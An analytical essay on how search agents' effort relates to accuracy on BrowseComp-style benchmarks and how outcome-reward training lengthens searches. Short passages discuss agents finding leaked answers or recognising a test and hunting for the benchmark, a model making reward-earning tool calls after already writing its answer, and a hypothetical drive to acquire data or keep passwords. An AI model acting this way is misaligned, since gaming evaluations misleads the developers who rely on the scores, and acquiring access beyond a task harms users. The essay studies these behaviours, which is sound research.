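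Within each group, however, the relationship disappears. GPT-5 searched less than o3 and did better. Among the other four models, the one that searched most (Claude Opus 4) scored about the same as the one that searched least (GPT-4.1). The upward line therefore comes from the gap between the two groups, which also differ in other ways. For example, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5 and o3 at high reasoning effort, and a model that reasons more between searches should write better queries and judge candidates better.

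A little algebra shows how far such a line can be off. Suppose accuracy depends on effort $E$, measured in doublings of the number of searches, and on ability $S$:

$$A = \alpha + \beta E + \gamma S$$

Here $\beta$ is what we want to know, the gain from doubling the searches of a given model. A straight line fitted to $A$ and $E$ alone, across models, has the slope

$$\beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(E,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

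The second term is the accuracy that comes from ability, since models that search more also tend to be more capable. If doubling a model's searches adds 3 points, and models that search twice as much score another 22 points higher because of their greater ability, the plot shows 25 points per doubling, though only 3 come from the extra searches.

The split for these six models is unknown. But when budget forcing more than doubled GLM-4.5's calls, accuracy rose by eight points, far less than the line would imply. The comparison is rough because both the benchmark and the model were different.

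A plot across models can also make searching look less useful than it is, because weak models may search more when they fail to find the answer. On K-BrowseComp, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 9.5 searches per attempt and scored 12%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 8.2 and scored 46%.

### Answers the model already knows

An agent may know the answer before it searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes three tests of this. In the first, models answered the questions without tools. In the second, they could search the BrowseComp-Plus collection, but the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. The third compared accuracy with normal web search on BrowseComp and on a new benchmark of recent facts, also called LiveBrowseComp. In the results below, the first two columns give Pass@4 for the first two tests, and the last two give average accuracy over four runs for the third.

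| Model | No tools (Pass@4) | Support removed (Pass@4) | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 62.4% | 31.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 59.0% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 60.6% | 30.5% |

Without searching, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four tries. Its accuracy in a single try could be anywhere from 11.1% (if it got each of those questions right only once) to 44.5% (if it got each right all four times). The instructions told the models to make their best guess when uncertain, so some of the right answers are likely to be lucky or half-informed guesses. Even so, 11% is a lot for questions designed to require browsing.

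When the supporting documents were removed, all six models did worse with tools than without them, and MiniMax fell to 8.0%. The paper concludes that agents rely on their own knowledge and use search mainly to confirm it, which it calls intrinsic knowledge dependence. On this view, an agent that finds no confirmation abandons a correct answer.

The drop has other possible causes, though. The remaining documents included many that Chen and colleagues had collected because they look relevant but don't help, so searching could only mislead the models. The instructions also differed. Without tools, the models had to commit to a guess, while the standard search instructions told most of them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that follows those search instructions should drop a remembered answer it can't support. That lowers its benchmark score, but many users would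 prefer it to a confident guess.

In the remaining test, the researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, that information came from the model's own reasoning, not search results, in more than half of the queries, and the share passed 60% late in the run. Agents used supporting evidence within three rounds of retrieving it less than a third of the time. These figures fit the paper's conclusion but don't establish it. A person working on the video game question would also think of candidates and look them up, and a candidate that first appears in the model's reasoning may be a new inference from the clues instead of a memory.

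#### What memory does to the curve

An agent can use its memory to find a decisive document, so a memory score of 44.5% is compatible with Liu and Zhu's finding that agents were right only 2.2% of the time without such a document. If a model half remembers the right game series, it can put the name in its first query and find a page that confirms it. That run counts as a successful search, and the page is real evidence, but the model didn't have to discover the series. The test with the supporting documents removed is consistent with this, since agents that found no confirmation rarely gave the right answer.

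In the model of repeated searches, memory gives some questions a very high chance $p$ that a search succeeds, which makes the curve steep at the start. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a cluster of BrowseComp questions that agents finish within very few rounds, which largely disappears on its new questions. The early part of a BrowseComp curve may therefore measure how quickly an agent confirms what it already knows, while the later part probably depends more on finding new information.

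The height of a curve is also a poor measure of research skill. Over four tries, tools added 28.5 points to MiniMax's BrowseComp score and 49.4 points to that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which answered far fewer questions correctly without them. With tools, the two models were about three points apart, so a leaderboard would rank them as nearly equal even though search contributed much more to DeepSeek's score.

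#### Questions about recent facts

The LiveBrowseComp benchmark has 335 human-written questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the 90 days before its construction. The facts come from sources such as film databases, earthquake records and lists of software flaws. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

With search, the 11 models in the main test scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop ranged from 14 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 36 for Seed 2.0. Harder questions don't seem to be the reason, because people who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's.

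The paper attributes the drops to models no longer being able to answer from memory. That is probably part of the explanation, but something else must have lowered most of the scores. If memory were the main cause, MiniMax should have fallen much further than the others in the table, since it scored about twice as high without tools. It fell by 32.4 points, while GLM 5.1 fell by 34.1 and Kimi K2.5, which had the lowest score without tools, fell by 30.1. One possible cause is that search engines rank obscure new pages badly for the kind of queries that agents write. BrowseComp's answers have also had more time to spread online.

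In these results, searching added at least 26 points, raising the models' scores from under 2% to between 28% and 43%. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) tests the same thing with 400 English and 400 Chinese questions that a team of AI agents built from recent web pages. Leading models scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them. Agents can evidently find things they don't know, but neither benchmark's headline comparison varies how much an agent searches, so these results don't show what a longer search adds.

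### Leaked answers

An agent that lands on a web page containing BrowseComp's answers gets the question right without solving it.

Leaked answers can make accuracy rise with effort in almost the same way as legitimate searching does. If each search has a small chance of turning up a leaked answer, the chance that a run finds at least one follows the same formula as the chance of finding the answer properly. The leaks therefore couldn't be detected from the shape of the curve.

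In March 2026, a month after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran an improved method for detecting what it calls unintended solutions and corrected the model's BrowseComp scores (*System Card*, 2026).

| | Newly flagged questions | Share of 1,266 | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3 | 0.24% | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Several agents | 11 | 0.87% | 86.81% | 86.57% |

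The rate for several agents is more than three times the single-agent rate, as one would expect if they searched more. But the two rates may not be comparable, because the three single-agent cases are ones that an earlier check had missed, and the card doesn't give the number that check had caught. Three cases are also very few for estimating a rate.

Anthropic corrected the two scores differently. For the single agent, it marked the three answers as wrong. For the team, it blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 questions, and the team got eight right. Most of the leaked answers had therefore not changed the result, assuming the team didn't find another leak on the second attempt. Both scores fell by three questions, which left the team's lead at 2.84 points. If all 11 of its flagged answers were marked wrong, the team would still lead by 2.2 points.

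The card also has a chart of accuracy at different amounts of test-time compute. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent setting, so the other points on that chart may still include some leaked answers. The correction to the best setting was a quarter of a point, so any remaining leaks are likely to have a tiny effect on the slope.

The changelog links to an Anthropic post on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This could matter more than accidental leaks, because an agent that recognises a benchmark question could start looking for the benchmark instead of following the clues. Longer runs would give an agent more time both to come across leaked pages by chance and to search for the benchmark deliberately. Blocking known pages helps only if developers find the leaks before agents do.

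### Which gains survive

Question difficulty can't explain the gains in experiments where the same agent answers the same questions under different conditions. These include the eight points that GLM-4.5 gained from budget forcing and the gains from adding a verifier to a fixed set of runs. But difficulty does undermine the inference that long runs fail because they are long. AgentFounder's 17.5% and the extra searches in K-BrowseComp's wrong attempts can help predict which runs will fail, but they don't justify cutting those runs short.

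Differences in model ability can't explain the results of the same experiments, because the model stays the same. They could help explain the results of comparisons between models, and Anthropic's 80% figure if it compared whole systems. Search quality is a problem mainly for comparisons over time or between companies. It matters less when the same agent uses the same search tool throughout, although the live web can still change between tests.

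Memory is harder to rule out, because the main budget-forcing and voting experiments used older questions. It also makes lucky guesses a bigger problem for Pass@K, since MiniMax reached 44.5% in four tries without searching. A verifier could then pick out the right guess and make the system seem better at research than it is. This hardly matters to a user who just wants the answer, since a remembered answer that a search confirms is still right, but it makes the scores a less reliable guide to how the agent would do on new questions.

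Leaks are probably too rare to explain the larger gains. Anthropic's newly flagged cases affected fewer than 1% of questions, while the gains from forcing and from combining runs were eight points or more. The earlier experiments may have had more leaks if they blocked fewer pages, but leaks would have to be several times as common to explain gains that large.

Running one agent on LiveBrowseComp's questions with limits of, say, 25, 50 and 100 searches would address most of these objections at once. The model and the questions would stay the same, and the model could answer almost none of the questions from memory. Using a saved copy of the relevant pages would keep the search results fixed and exclude leaks.

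## How a reward for correct answers lengthens searches in training

With no instruction to continue, Gemini 2.5 Pro stops after about 14 searches on a BrowseComp question, while Rufus-Air averages 75 rounds of tool calls. Much of that difference probably comes from training. Many developers train search agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, and a program adjusts it to make the behaviour in its better attempts more likely. Even if the program scores only the final answers and never rewards a search directly, searching should become more common wherever it leads to more right answers.

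### What one more search is worth

Under an outcome reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward for answering is the chance of being right. Let $a_k$ be that chance after $k$ searches, and let each search cost $c$. Searching once more and then answering changes the expected reward by

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[a_{k+1}] - a_k - c$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything the search might return. The formula has no term for information as such. A search that returns ten new facts about the video games of 1992, but leaves the agent exactly as likely to answer correctly, earns nothing. If searches have a cost, it loses $c$.

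Some searches only pay off later. On the video game question, a search that names four candidate series is little help to an agent that has to answer immediately, but it makes the next few searches much more useful. To include this, let $V_k$ be the highest expected reward that is still possible after $k$ searches:

$$V_k = \max\{a_k,\ \mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}] - c\}$$

The first term is the value of answering now and the second is the value of continuing. At the limit of $n$ searches, the agent has to answer, so $V_n = a_n$. The list of series now has a value, which comes only from the right answers it leads to.

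If the reward includes no penalty for searching, training favours continuing as long as further searching would raise accuracy on average and the budget lasts. Once further searching makes no difference to average accuracy, the reward favours neither stopping nor continuing, so it discourages extra searches only if they lower accuracy. Adding any penalty for searching, such as a deduction for each tool call, makes the reward favour stopping at that point.

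### Why free evidence should help, and when it doesn't

The statistician I. J. Good gave a general reason to expect a gain from searching in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He proved that free evidence never lowers the expected result of an ideal reasoner. For a search agent, let $P(x)$ be the probability that answer $x$ is right, and let $e$ be whatever the next search returns. Then

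$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_x P(x\mid e)\big] \ \ge\ \max_x \mathbb{E}\big[P(x\mid e)\big] = \max_x P(x)$$

The left side is the reasoner's chance of being right if it answers after seeing the result, and the right side is its chance if it answers now. The left side can't be smaller, because the reasoner can always ignore the result and give the answer it would give now.

Suppose an agent has narrowed the video game question down to game A, with a 60% chance of being right, and game B, with 40%. It can open a page that has an 80% chance of supporting A if A is right, and a 30% chance of supporting A if B is right. The page will support A 60% of the time, and A then has an 80% chance of being right. The other 40% of the time, B becomes the better answer, with a 70% chance of being right. Opening the page therefore raises the expected accuracy from 60% to $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 76\%$.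 If nothing on the page could change the agent's answer, the gain would be zero.

Real agents don't meet the theorem's conditions. They can give a page too much weight, forget what they read, or keep an answer that the evidence no longer supports. *Beyond Ten Turns* (Gao, Fu et al., 2025) describes a GAIA question in which the agent has to identify an animal by comparing a 2021 article with two sets of papers. An agent built on the open model QwQ found the article and the papers after many tool calls, but missed important details and drew a wrong conclusion. It kept that conclusion even after finding information that led directly to the right answer, mice.

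Each search brings the run closer to overflowing its context window, so searching usually has a drawback even when the reward doesn't penalise it. For some agents, $\mathbb{E}[a_{k+1}]$ is therefore lower than $a_k$, and stopping sooner raises the expected reward. Using the evidence better also raises it, and training can change both when an agent stops and how well it uses what it has found.

### How a cost stops the search

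The earlier example with three equal groups of questions, where $p$ is 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, shows how much a penalty for searching can matter. Suppose the agent doesn't know which group its question belongs to, recognises the right answer as soon as it appears and can't guess it before then.

As before, the next search has a 3.7% chance of succeeding at the start, 2.0% after ten failures, 0.36% after 100 and 0.10% after 1,000. Under these assumptions, one more search raises expected accuracy by the same amount, so the agent should stop when that chance falls below the penalty per search. The table compares penalties in percentage points of accuracy, with a limit of 1,000 searches.

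| Cost per search | Failures before stopping | Average searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 47 | 31 | 47% |
| 0.2 points | 230 | 102 | 70% |
| None | 1,000 (the limit) | 247 | 88% |

With a penalty of half a point per attempt, the agent stops searching well before 100 attempts. With no penalty, it continues to the limit on every question it hasn't solved. It does the same when the penalty is below 0.1 points, because its chance of success never drops below 0.1%, the chance for the hardest group. A very small penalty may therefore have no effect on how long an agent searches, while a slightly larger one shortens the search a lot.

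The last row holds only if the agent always recognises the right answer. If more searching makes the right answer harder to choose, so that accuracy peaks and then falls, an outcome reward favours stopping near the peak, even when searches carry no penalty.

### One training step on eight runs

A training program doesn't know any of these probabilities. It has to estimate what pays from the runs it has. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which both Gao and colleagues and *MiroThinker* (2025), a report on a family of open research agents, use. It works as follows:

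1. The model attempts the same question several times, and the runs differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. A checker, often another language model, compares each final answer with the correct one and gives the run its reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward. The result is the run's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model to make the text it wrote in above-average runs more likely, including its search queries, and the text in below-average runs less likely.

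In *MiroThinker*, the advantage of run $i$ in a group of $G$ runs is

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

where $R_i$ is the run's reward. Now suppose that four of eight runs on a question are short and four are long.

| Short runs right | Long runs right | Average reward | Summed advantage, short | Summed advantage, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.375 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
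| 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.875 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

In the top row, the four short runs earn a total reward of 1, which is 0.5 less than four average runs would earn. The long runs together earn 0.5 more than the same number of average runs, so the training step makes their behaviour more likely. The bottom row could be an easy question where extra searching only adds confusion. There, the same method and reward make long runs less likely.

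For any number of short runs $n_S$ and long runs $n_L$, the summed advantage of the long runs is

$$\frac{n_L\,n_S}{n_L+n_S}\,(\bar R_L - \bar R_S)$$

where $\bar R_L$ and $\bar R_S$ are the average rewards of the long and short runs. Its sign depends only on which kind of run was right more often on that question. The comparison between runs on the same question also removes the confounding by difficulty that makes long runs look bad across a whole benchmark.

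Some versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The signs stay the same, but the 0.5 becomes 1.03 in the top row and 1.51 in the bottom row. The easy question then pushes the model towards short runs almost 50% more strongly than the difficult question pushes it towards long runs.

A single group is very weak evidence about whether short or long runs work better. If every run had a 50% chance of being right regardless of length, the four short runs and the four long runs would still have different numbers of right answers in 73% of groups. Each of those groups would push the model toward shorter or longer runs by chance, and these pushes cancel out only over many questions.

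#### Which questions affect training

When every run in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so the question has no effect on training. Gao and colleagues remove such questions from each training step. In the three-group example, the limit on searches determines which questions are left. The table shows the chance that eight runs on a question include both right and wrong answers.

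| Searches allowed | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29% | 91% | 21% |
| 300 | 0% | 33% | 91% |

With 30 searches, the middle group has the most influence on training. With 300, nearly all runs on the easy questions succeed, and most of the remaining influence comes from questions that typically take hundreds of searches. As runs get longer, training therefore depends increasingly on the questions where long searches help. A low limit prevents this shift, which could be one reason Gao and colleagues blame limits of ten turns or fewer for the simple strategies of earlier search agents.

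The method also depends on the model already making some long runs. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) found that tool use rose during training with all three methods it compared, but models that started with few tool calls still made fewer than the others at the end.

### When wrong runs contain more of the calls

A real run is a series of choices, although the eight-run example treats its length as a single choice. Training applies the same advantage to every choice in a run, so when a run ends in a wrong answer, its good searches become less likely along with the mistake that spoiled it. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works out when this makes tool calls less likely overall.

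The paper analyses a version of GRPO that counts each run's reward once per turn, where a turn is one piece of writing by the model, such as a tool call or the final answer. The total credit on tool calls in a group is the sum of the advantages over all the tokens in those calls, divided by the number of tokens $N$ that the model wrote in the group:

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\,\big(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-}\big)$$

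Here $M$ is the number of turns and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over those turns. The average number of tool-call tokens per turn is $\bar m^{+}$ in correct runs and $\bar m^{-}$ in wrong ones. Since $M$, $\sigma$ and $N$ are all positive, the total is negative exactly when wrong runs average more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones.

The advantages add up to zero over all the turns, so the positive and negative credit would cancel exactly if every turn contained the same amount of tool-call text. Extra tool-call text in the wrong runs makes the total credit for that text negative, even if most of the runs are right.

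The result assumes that rewards are 0 or 1, the group contains both right and wrong runs, the current model produced the runs, and every token counts equally in the update. If the program averages rewards over runs instead of turns but still counts every token equally, the sign depends on the amount of tool-call text per run. If it averages over runs and gives every run the same total weight, as in Gao and colleagues' formula, the sign depends on the share of a run's text that is in tool calls.

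#### What happened in the experiments

The experiments in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* used Python instead of web search, and the tasks were maths problems. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters, improved to 39.0% accuracy on held-out problems by step 200 of training, then fell to 26.6% by step 500. The comparison model without tools scored 35%. The share of Python calls that ran successfully averaged 69% in the first 200 steps and 48% in the next 300.

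Total tool credit was negative in 404 of the 500 training steps. Weighting every run equally would have made it negative in only 41 steps on the same data, so the effect depends heavily on how runs are weighted, which is unrelated to the reward.

Failed calls partly explain why wrong runs contained so much tool text. In tests at step 500, the model called Python again on the next turn 89% of the time after a first call failed and 12% of the time after a first call succeeded. A run with broken code therefore tends to be longer and wrong, and the program penalises the attempts to fix the code as well as the original error.

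This model used its tool more as training went on, even though the total credit was negative. The share of runs with at least one call rose from 68% in the first 200 steps to 72% in the next 300. The average number of calls rose from 1.1 to 2.0 in wrong runs and stayed at about 1.1 to 1.2 in right runs.

#### Negative credit and longer searches together

The total can be negative while searching still increases. Suppose eight runs on one question all fail to find the answer in their first ten searches. Four then end with a wrong guess. The other four continue, and one finds the answer on its 20th search, while three give a wrong answer after 40 searches. The average reward is 0.125.

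| Runs | Searches per run | Advantage per run | Summed advantage | Searches × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 that stopped early | 10 | −0.125 | −0.5 | −5 |
| 1 that found the answer | 20 | +0.875 | +0.875 | +17.5 |
| 3 that continued and failed | 40 | −0.125 | −0.375 | −15 |

If every search uses the same amount of text and every token counts equally, the total credit on searches is −2.5. But the advantages of the four runs that continued past the tenth search sum to +0.5, and those of the four that stopped sum to −0.5. Training therefore makes continuing at that point more likely, as it should, because one of the runs that continued gave the only right answer.

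The effect on search length then depends on how well the model distinguishes one situation from another. If it has a single general tendency to call the search tool, this training step weakens that tendency, because the successful run stopped at 20 searches while the failures went on to 40. If its tendency to search depends on whether it has found a convincing answer, the step can make it more likely to keep searching when it hasn't. Language models can make this distinction because they base each action on the text so far. However, changing a model's behavior in one situation also tends to change it in others, and small models may separate the situations badly.

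#### A model that stopped using its tool

A smaller model in the same paper, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, came to answer almost entirely without tools when trained with an existing method called ReTool. Over the first 100 training steps, it used Python in only 1.49% of 25,600 runs, although its instructions required it to use Python at least once before answering. In 73 of those steps, it made no calls at all.

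Negative tool credit may have contributed to this, but the model's poor tool use is a simpler explanation. Before any training, instructing the model to use the tool lowered its average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 21.0% to 5.5%. If a model is that bad at using a tool, a reward for correct answers should push it towards answering directly, however the program divides the credit.

The paper's own training method counteracts negative tool credit and also rewards whichever did better on a question, using the tool or answering directly. Trained this way, the same model used Python in 76% of runs and got 48.1% of its training answers right, about the same as the 49.2% it reached with ReTool. Using Python therefore brought no visible gain in reward during training. But on the six benchmarks, the model that kept using Python scored 33.2%, compared with 28.6% for the model trained with ReTool.

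Removing only the correction for negative credit lowered the score from 33.2% to 30.3%, which suggests that the division of credit matters. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar behaviour with image tools. When rewarded only for accuracy, the model often skipped the tools and guessed from the original picture. Adding a reward that depended on tool use increased the number of calls, but the model often wrote its answer before making them. Those calls earned reward without contributing to the answer, which can't happen when the reward depends only on accuracy.

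Agents are less likely to abandon search on BrowseComp-style questions because they can rarely answer them without it. Developers also choose training questions that are hard to answer without searching. Gao and colleagues, for example, removed generated questions that a model could answer directly.

### Agents that learned to search longer

*MiroThinker* directly compares an agent before and after reinforcement learning. MiroMind trained the 30-billion-parameter model in three stages. The model first learned to imitate runs by other models. It then learned from pairs of runs on the same question to prefer the one with the right answer. The last stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO in an environment with real-time web search.

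The reward in that last stage is

$$R = \alpha_c R_{\text{correct}} - \alpha_f R_{\text{format}}$$

where $R_{\text{correct}}$ measures whether the answer is right, $R_{\text{format}}$ is a penalty for ignoring the required format, and the two coefficients set their weights. Nothing in it depends on the number of searches. Even so, the final model made substantially longer runs than the version that had only learned by imitation, on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. Its accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher on average.

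As the paper gives it, the update also weights every token equally, so longer runs have more total influence. Wrong runs tend to be longer on benchmarks like these, so the total credit on tool calls may well have been negative for much of the training. If so, the searches still got longer.

The longer runs fit the prediction, but they don't account for the whole gain in accuracy. The training that lengthened the agent's searches could also have taught it to write better queries, read pages more carefully or recognise a wrong candidate sooner. The comparison also leaves out the middle stage, so learning from pairs may have contributed to both length and accuracy. Testing both versions with the same number of searches would show how much of the gain remains without the extra length.

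*MiroThinker* also notes that some of the final model's extra tool calls added little or repeated earlier ones, and that its reasoning could become too long and repetitive. A reward that doesn't penalize searches would allow this, since a redundant search doesn't change the reward as long as the final answer is still right.

#### Which runs the program discards

The choice of which runs to train on can change what the reward favours. To keep uninformative failures out of training, *MiroThinker* discarded wrong runs that ended prematurely without real exploration or got stuck repeating the same action. This filtering could also affect search length.

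In the group where one of four short runs and two of four long runs are right, suppose the program discards the three wrong short runs before it calculates the average. Five runs remain, with an average reward of 0.6. The remaining short run then has an advantage of +0.4 and the long runs have a total of −0.4, so the step favours short runs. If the program instead discards the two wrong long runs, the long runs' total advantage rises from +0.5 to +1.0. The net effect in *MiroThinker* depends on how many runs of each kind the filter removed. Discarding early failures can't explain why the searches got longer, because those failures would have counted against stopping too soon.

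#### Forty calls per run in *Beyond Ten Turns*

Gao and colleagues trained an agent based on QwQ-32B with a limit of 128 turns. Its reward came from a language model that judged the final answer, with no separate term for format or length. Tool calls rose to around 40 by training step 200, with peaks of up to 70.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 43.7% | 58.7% |
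| xbench-DeepSearch | 28.7% | 51.1% |
| Frames | 59.9% | 74.5% |

The figures are averages over four runs per question. Pass@4 rose as well, by 24 points on xbench-DeepSearch.

Here, too, the agent's skill and the length of its searches changed together. In another test, Gao and colleagues held skill fixed and made the trained agent use its tools for a minimum number of turns. Its average accuracy on the three benchmarks rose with the minimum, so at least some of the benefit seems to come from the additional searching itself.

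The choice of questions probably contributed to the longer runs. In the second of two training stages, the group kept only questions that took at least five tool calls to solve, which removed many that short runs answer as well as long ones. The reward still depends only on the answer, but an agent that stops after two or three searches rarely earns it on the remaining questions. During the second stage, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.7% on GAIA and from 42.1% to 51.1% on xbench-DeepSearch.

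The group's smaller models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, were trained on easier questions. They used a fixed copy of Wikipedia with a limit of 32 turns, and their searches rose to only about six per question. This fits the prediction that a reward for correct answers lengthens searches only as far as more searching helps the model answer correctly. However, the models also differed in ability. The 7B version never learned to open web pages properly, while the 14B version learned to do so late in training.

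#### Counts from 2026

In *MTA-Agent* (2026), reinforcement learning nearly doubled the average length of a run, from 2.27 turns to 4.28. The agent is an eight-billion-parameter model that uses web search to answer questions about images. Before training, 62% of its runs stopped after one or two turns.

The agent's use of web search rose from 72% to 99% and its use of reverse image search from 55% to 79%, while it relied less on tools for extracting page content and reading text in images. Training seems to have shifted the agent towards the tools that helped with these questions. If it had encouraged tool calls in general, use of all four tools should have risen.

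Some developers do reward tool use to a small extent. Rufus-Air's training on search questions rewards a correct answer only if the run includes at least two successful tool calls. Chang and colleagues added this condition to keep the model from answering from memory. They acknowledge that a model could still make two irrelevant searches and then answer from memory, and they check runs for this. The condition can explain the first two calls in a run, but not the dozens that usually follow.

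Training can also shorten runs while raising accuracy. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), reinforcement learning reduced the average number of calls in successful BrowseComp runs from 40.0 to 37.1 and raised accuracy by 1.6 points. More runs also finished within the limits on calls and context. A run that hits a limit before it answers earns no reward, so an agent that already searches for a long time can gain reward by wasting fewer calls. *ModalSearcher* (2026) found the same tendency with a reward weighted 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for a valid format. Over 110 training steps, its agent repeated fewer searches and hit the turn limit less often, although the reward penalized neither.

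## Whether longer searches show a general drive to acquire

Training with an outcome reward made several agents search for longer, and an observer of one of these runs might conclude that the agent now seeks information for its own sake. At least four different things could lie behind a long search, though:

1. A selective policy searches in the kinds of situation where searching has paid. On the video game question, an agent with such a policy keeps searching because one candidate series is still unchecked, and it stops once an answer fits all the clues.
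2. A carried-over habit is a tendency to search that formed where searching paid and persists where it doesn't. The agent might run ten searches on how many eggs tigers lay, simply because it usually searches before it answers.
3. Instrumental reasoning works out, in the case at hand, that information would serve the agent's goal. The agent reasons that it can't choose between two games without the photographer's publication, so it looks for the publication.
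4. A general acquisitive drive is a disposition to gather information, access or resources across tasks, even where doing so does not help the task at hand. An agent with this drive might answer the question and then copy the whole game database, or keep a password that it came across.

One agent can have several of these at once. A habit and a drive differ mainly in breadth. A habit of searching before answering applies when the agent is answering questions, whereas a general drive to acquire would also appear in coding or customer service. It would also extend to resources such as storage space and computing time.

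### Instrumental convergence

The worry about a general drive draws on an older argument that information and resources help with most goals. A hospital and a shipping company, for example, have different goals, but both do better with more money and better information. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that advanced goal-directed systems will tend to acquire resources unless their designers counteract the tendency. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) states the general version, the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include acquiring resources and improving one's own thinking.

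Omohundro's "drive" is closer to instrumental reasoning than to the general acquisitive drive defined above, because his systems acquire things to serve their goals. Good's theorem on free evidence supports a narrow version of the same idea.

The thesis's prediction for a search agent depends on how far the agent's goals extend. An agent whose only goal is to answer one question, and whose run ends with the answer, has no use for facts about other questions or for access to an unrelated database. It has an instrumental reason to search only as far as searching improves the answer. It would have reason to acquire more if its goals outlasted the run or its memory carried over to the next one. A long search on a single question is therefore weak evidence of a general drive to acquire, even if the agent reasons as Bostrom describes.

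### The argument from the reward

The case against reading long searches as a sign of a drive has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On hard questions, an agent that searches more gives more right answers, up to a limit that depends on the model and the question.
2. The training program rewards right answers.
3. Training makes a behaviour more likely if it is more common in the runs that earn above-average rewards.
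4. Training therefore lengthens searches wherever longer searches give more right answers, whether or not the agent has a general acquisitive drive.

Each premise has exceptions, such as easy questions where extra searching does harm, rewards that also require tool calls, and the negative tool credit described above. These exceptions affect when searches get longer, but we don't need a general drive to acquire to explain any of them.

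The longer searches can be explained by a question, a reward and an update to the model, without assuming a drive to acquire. But this explanation leaves open what the model has learned internally, so it doesn't rule out such a drive.

### How much a long search shifts the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that an agent has a general acquisitive drive, and $L$ the observation that it searches for a long time on hard questions. Then

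$$\frac{P(D\mid L)}{P(\neg D\mid L)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\neg D)} \times \frac{P(L\mid D)}{P(L\mid \neg D)}$$

Suppose the initial probability of a general drive to acquire is 10%, and this kind of training produces long searches 95% of the time in agents with the drive and 90% of the time in agents without it. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so observing long searches raises the probability of a drive from 10% to only 10.5%. These numbers are invented, but any two nearly equal likelihoods would change the probability very little.

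Seeing the agent search at length on a thousand more hard questions would add little evidence of a drive, because the same fact about the reward explains all of those searches. Short searches would be more informative. With these numbers, they have a 5% chance of occurring in an agent with a drive and a 10% chance in one without, so seeing them would lower the probability of a drive to about 5%.

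An observation is much stronger evidence of a drive to acquire if agents without the drive rarely produce it. If agents with the drive save unrelated passwords in 20% of tests and other agents do so in 1%, a single case raises the probability that an agent has the drive from 10% to 69%.

### One reward, three outcomes

A reward for correct answers doesn't always increase tool use. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images and can zoom into part of an image or run Python code. Each version first learned to imitate 2,000 example runs. A quarter of these runs used no tools, and the number of tool calls in the rest differed between versions. All three versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers.

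The arrows in the table go from before reinforcement learning to after it, on 6,431 test questions.

| Calls per tool-using example | Runs that use a tool | Accuracy with tools available | Accuracy with tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% → 75.0% | 59.3% → 67.7% | 59.7% → 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5% → 20.8% | 47.4% → 67.7% | 62.1% → 70.6% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% → 5.4% | 43.5% → 66.2% | 63.5% → 68.9% |

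The version that had imitated the most tool calls almost stopped using tools. Hu and colleagues explain the direction of the change with an idealised model of training. Let $I$ be the share of runs on a question that use a tool, $C$ the accuracy of those runs, and $D$ the accuracy of runs without tools. Over training time, the share changes at the rate

$$\dot I = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

Tool use therefore grows only where runs with tools are right more often than runs without them. The results roughly agree with this. If accuracy with tools removed is used to estimate $D$, the four-or-more version started with $C$ at about 24% and $D$ at 64%, and its tool use collapsed. For the one-call version, both were about 59%, and its tool use changed much less.

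The one-call version also shows how tool use can persist as a habit. After training, it used tools in three quarters of its runs, although removing the tools made practically no difference to its accuracy. As with redundant searches, the reward did not favor runs without these calls.

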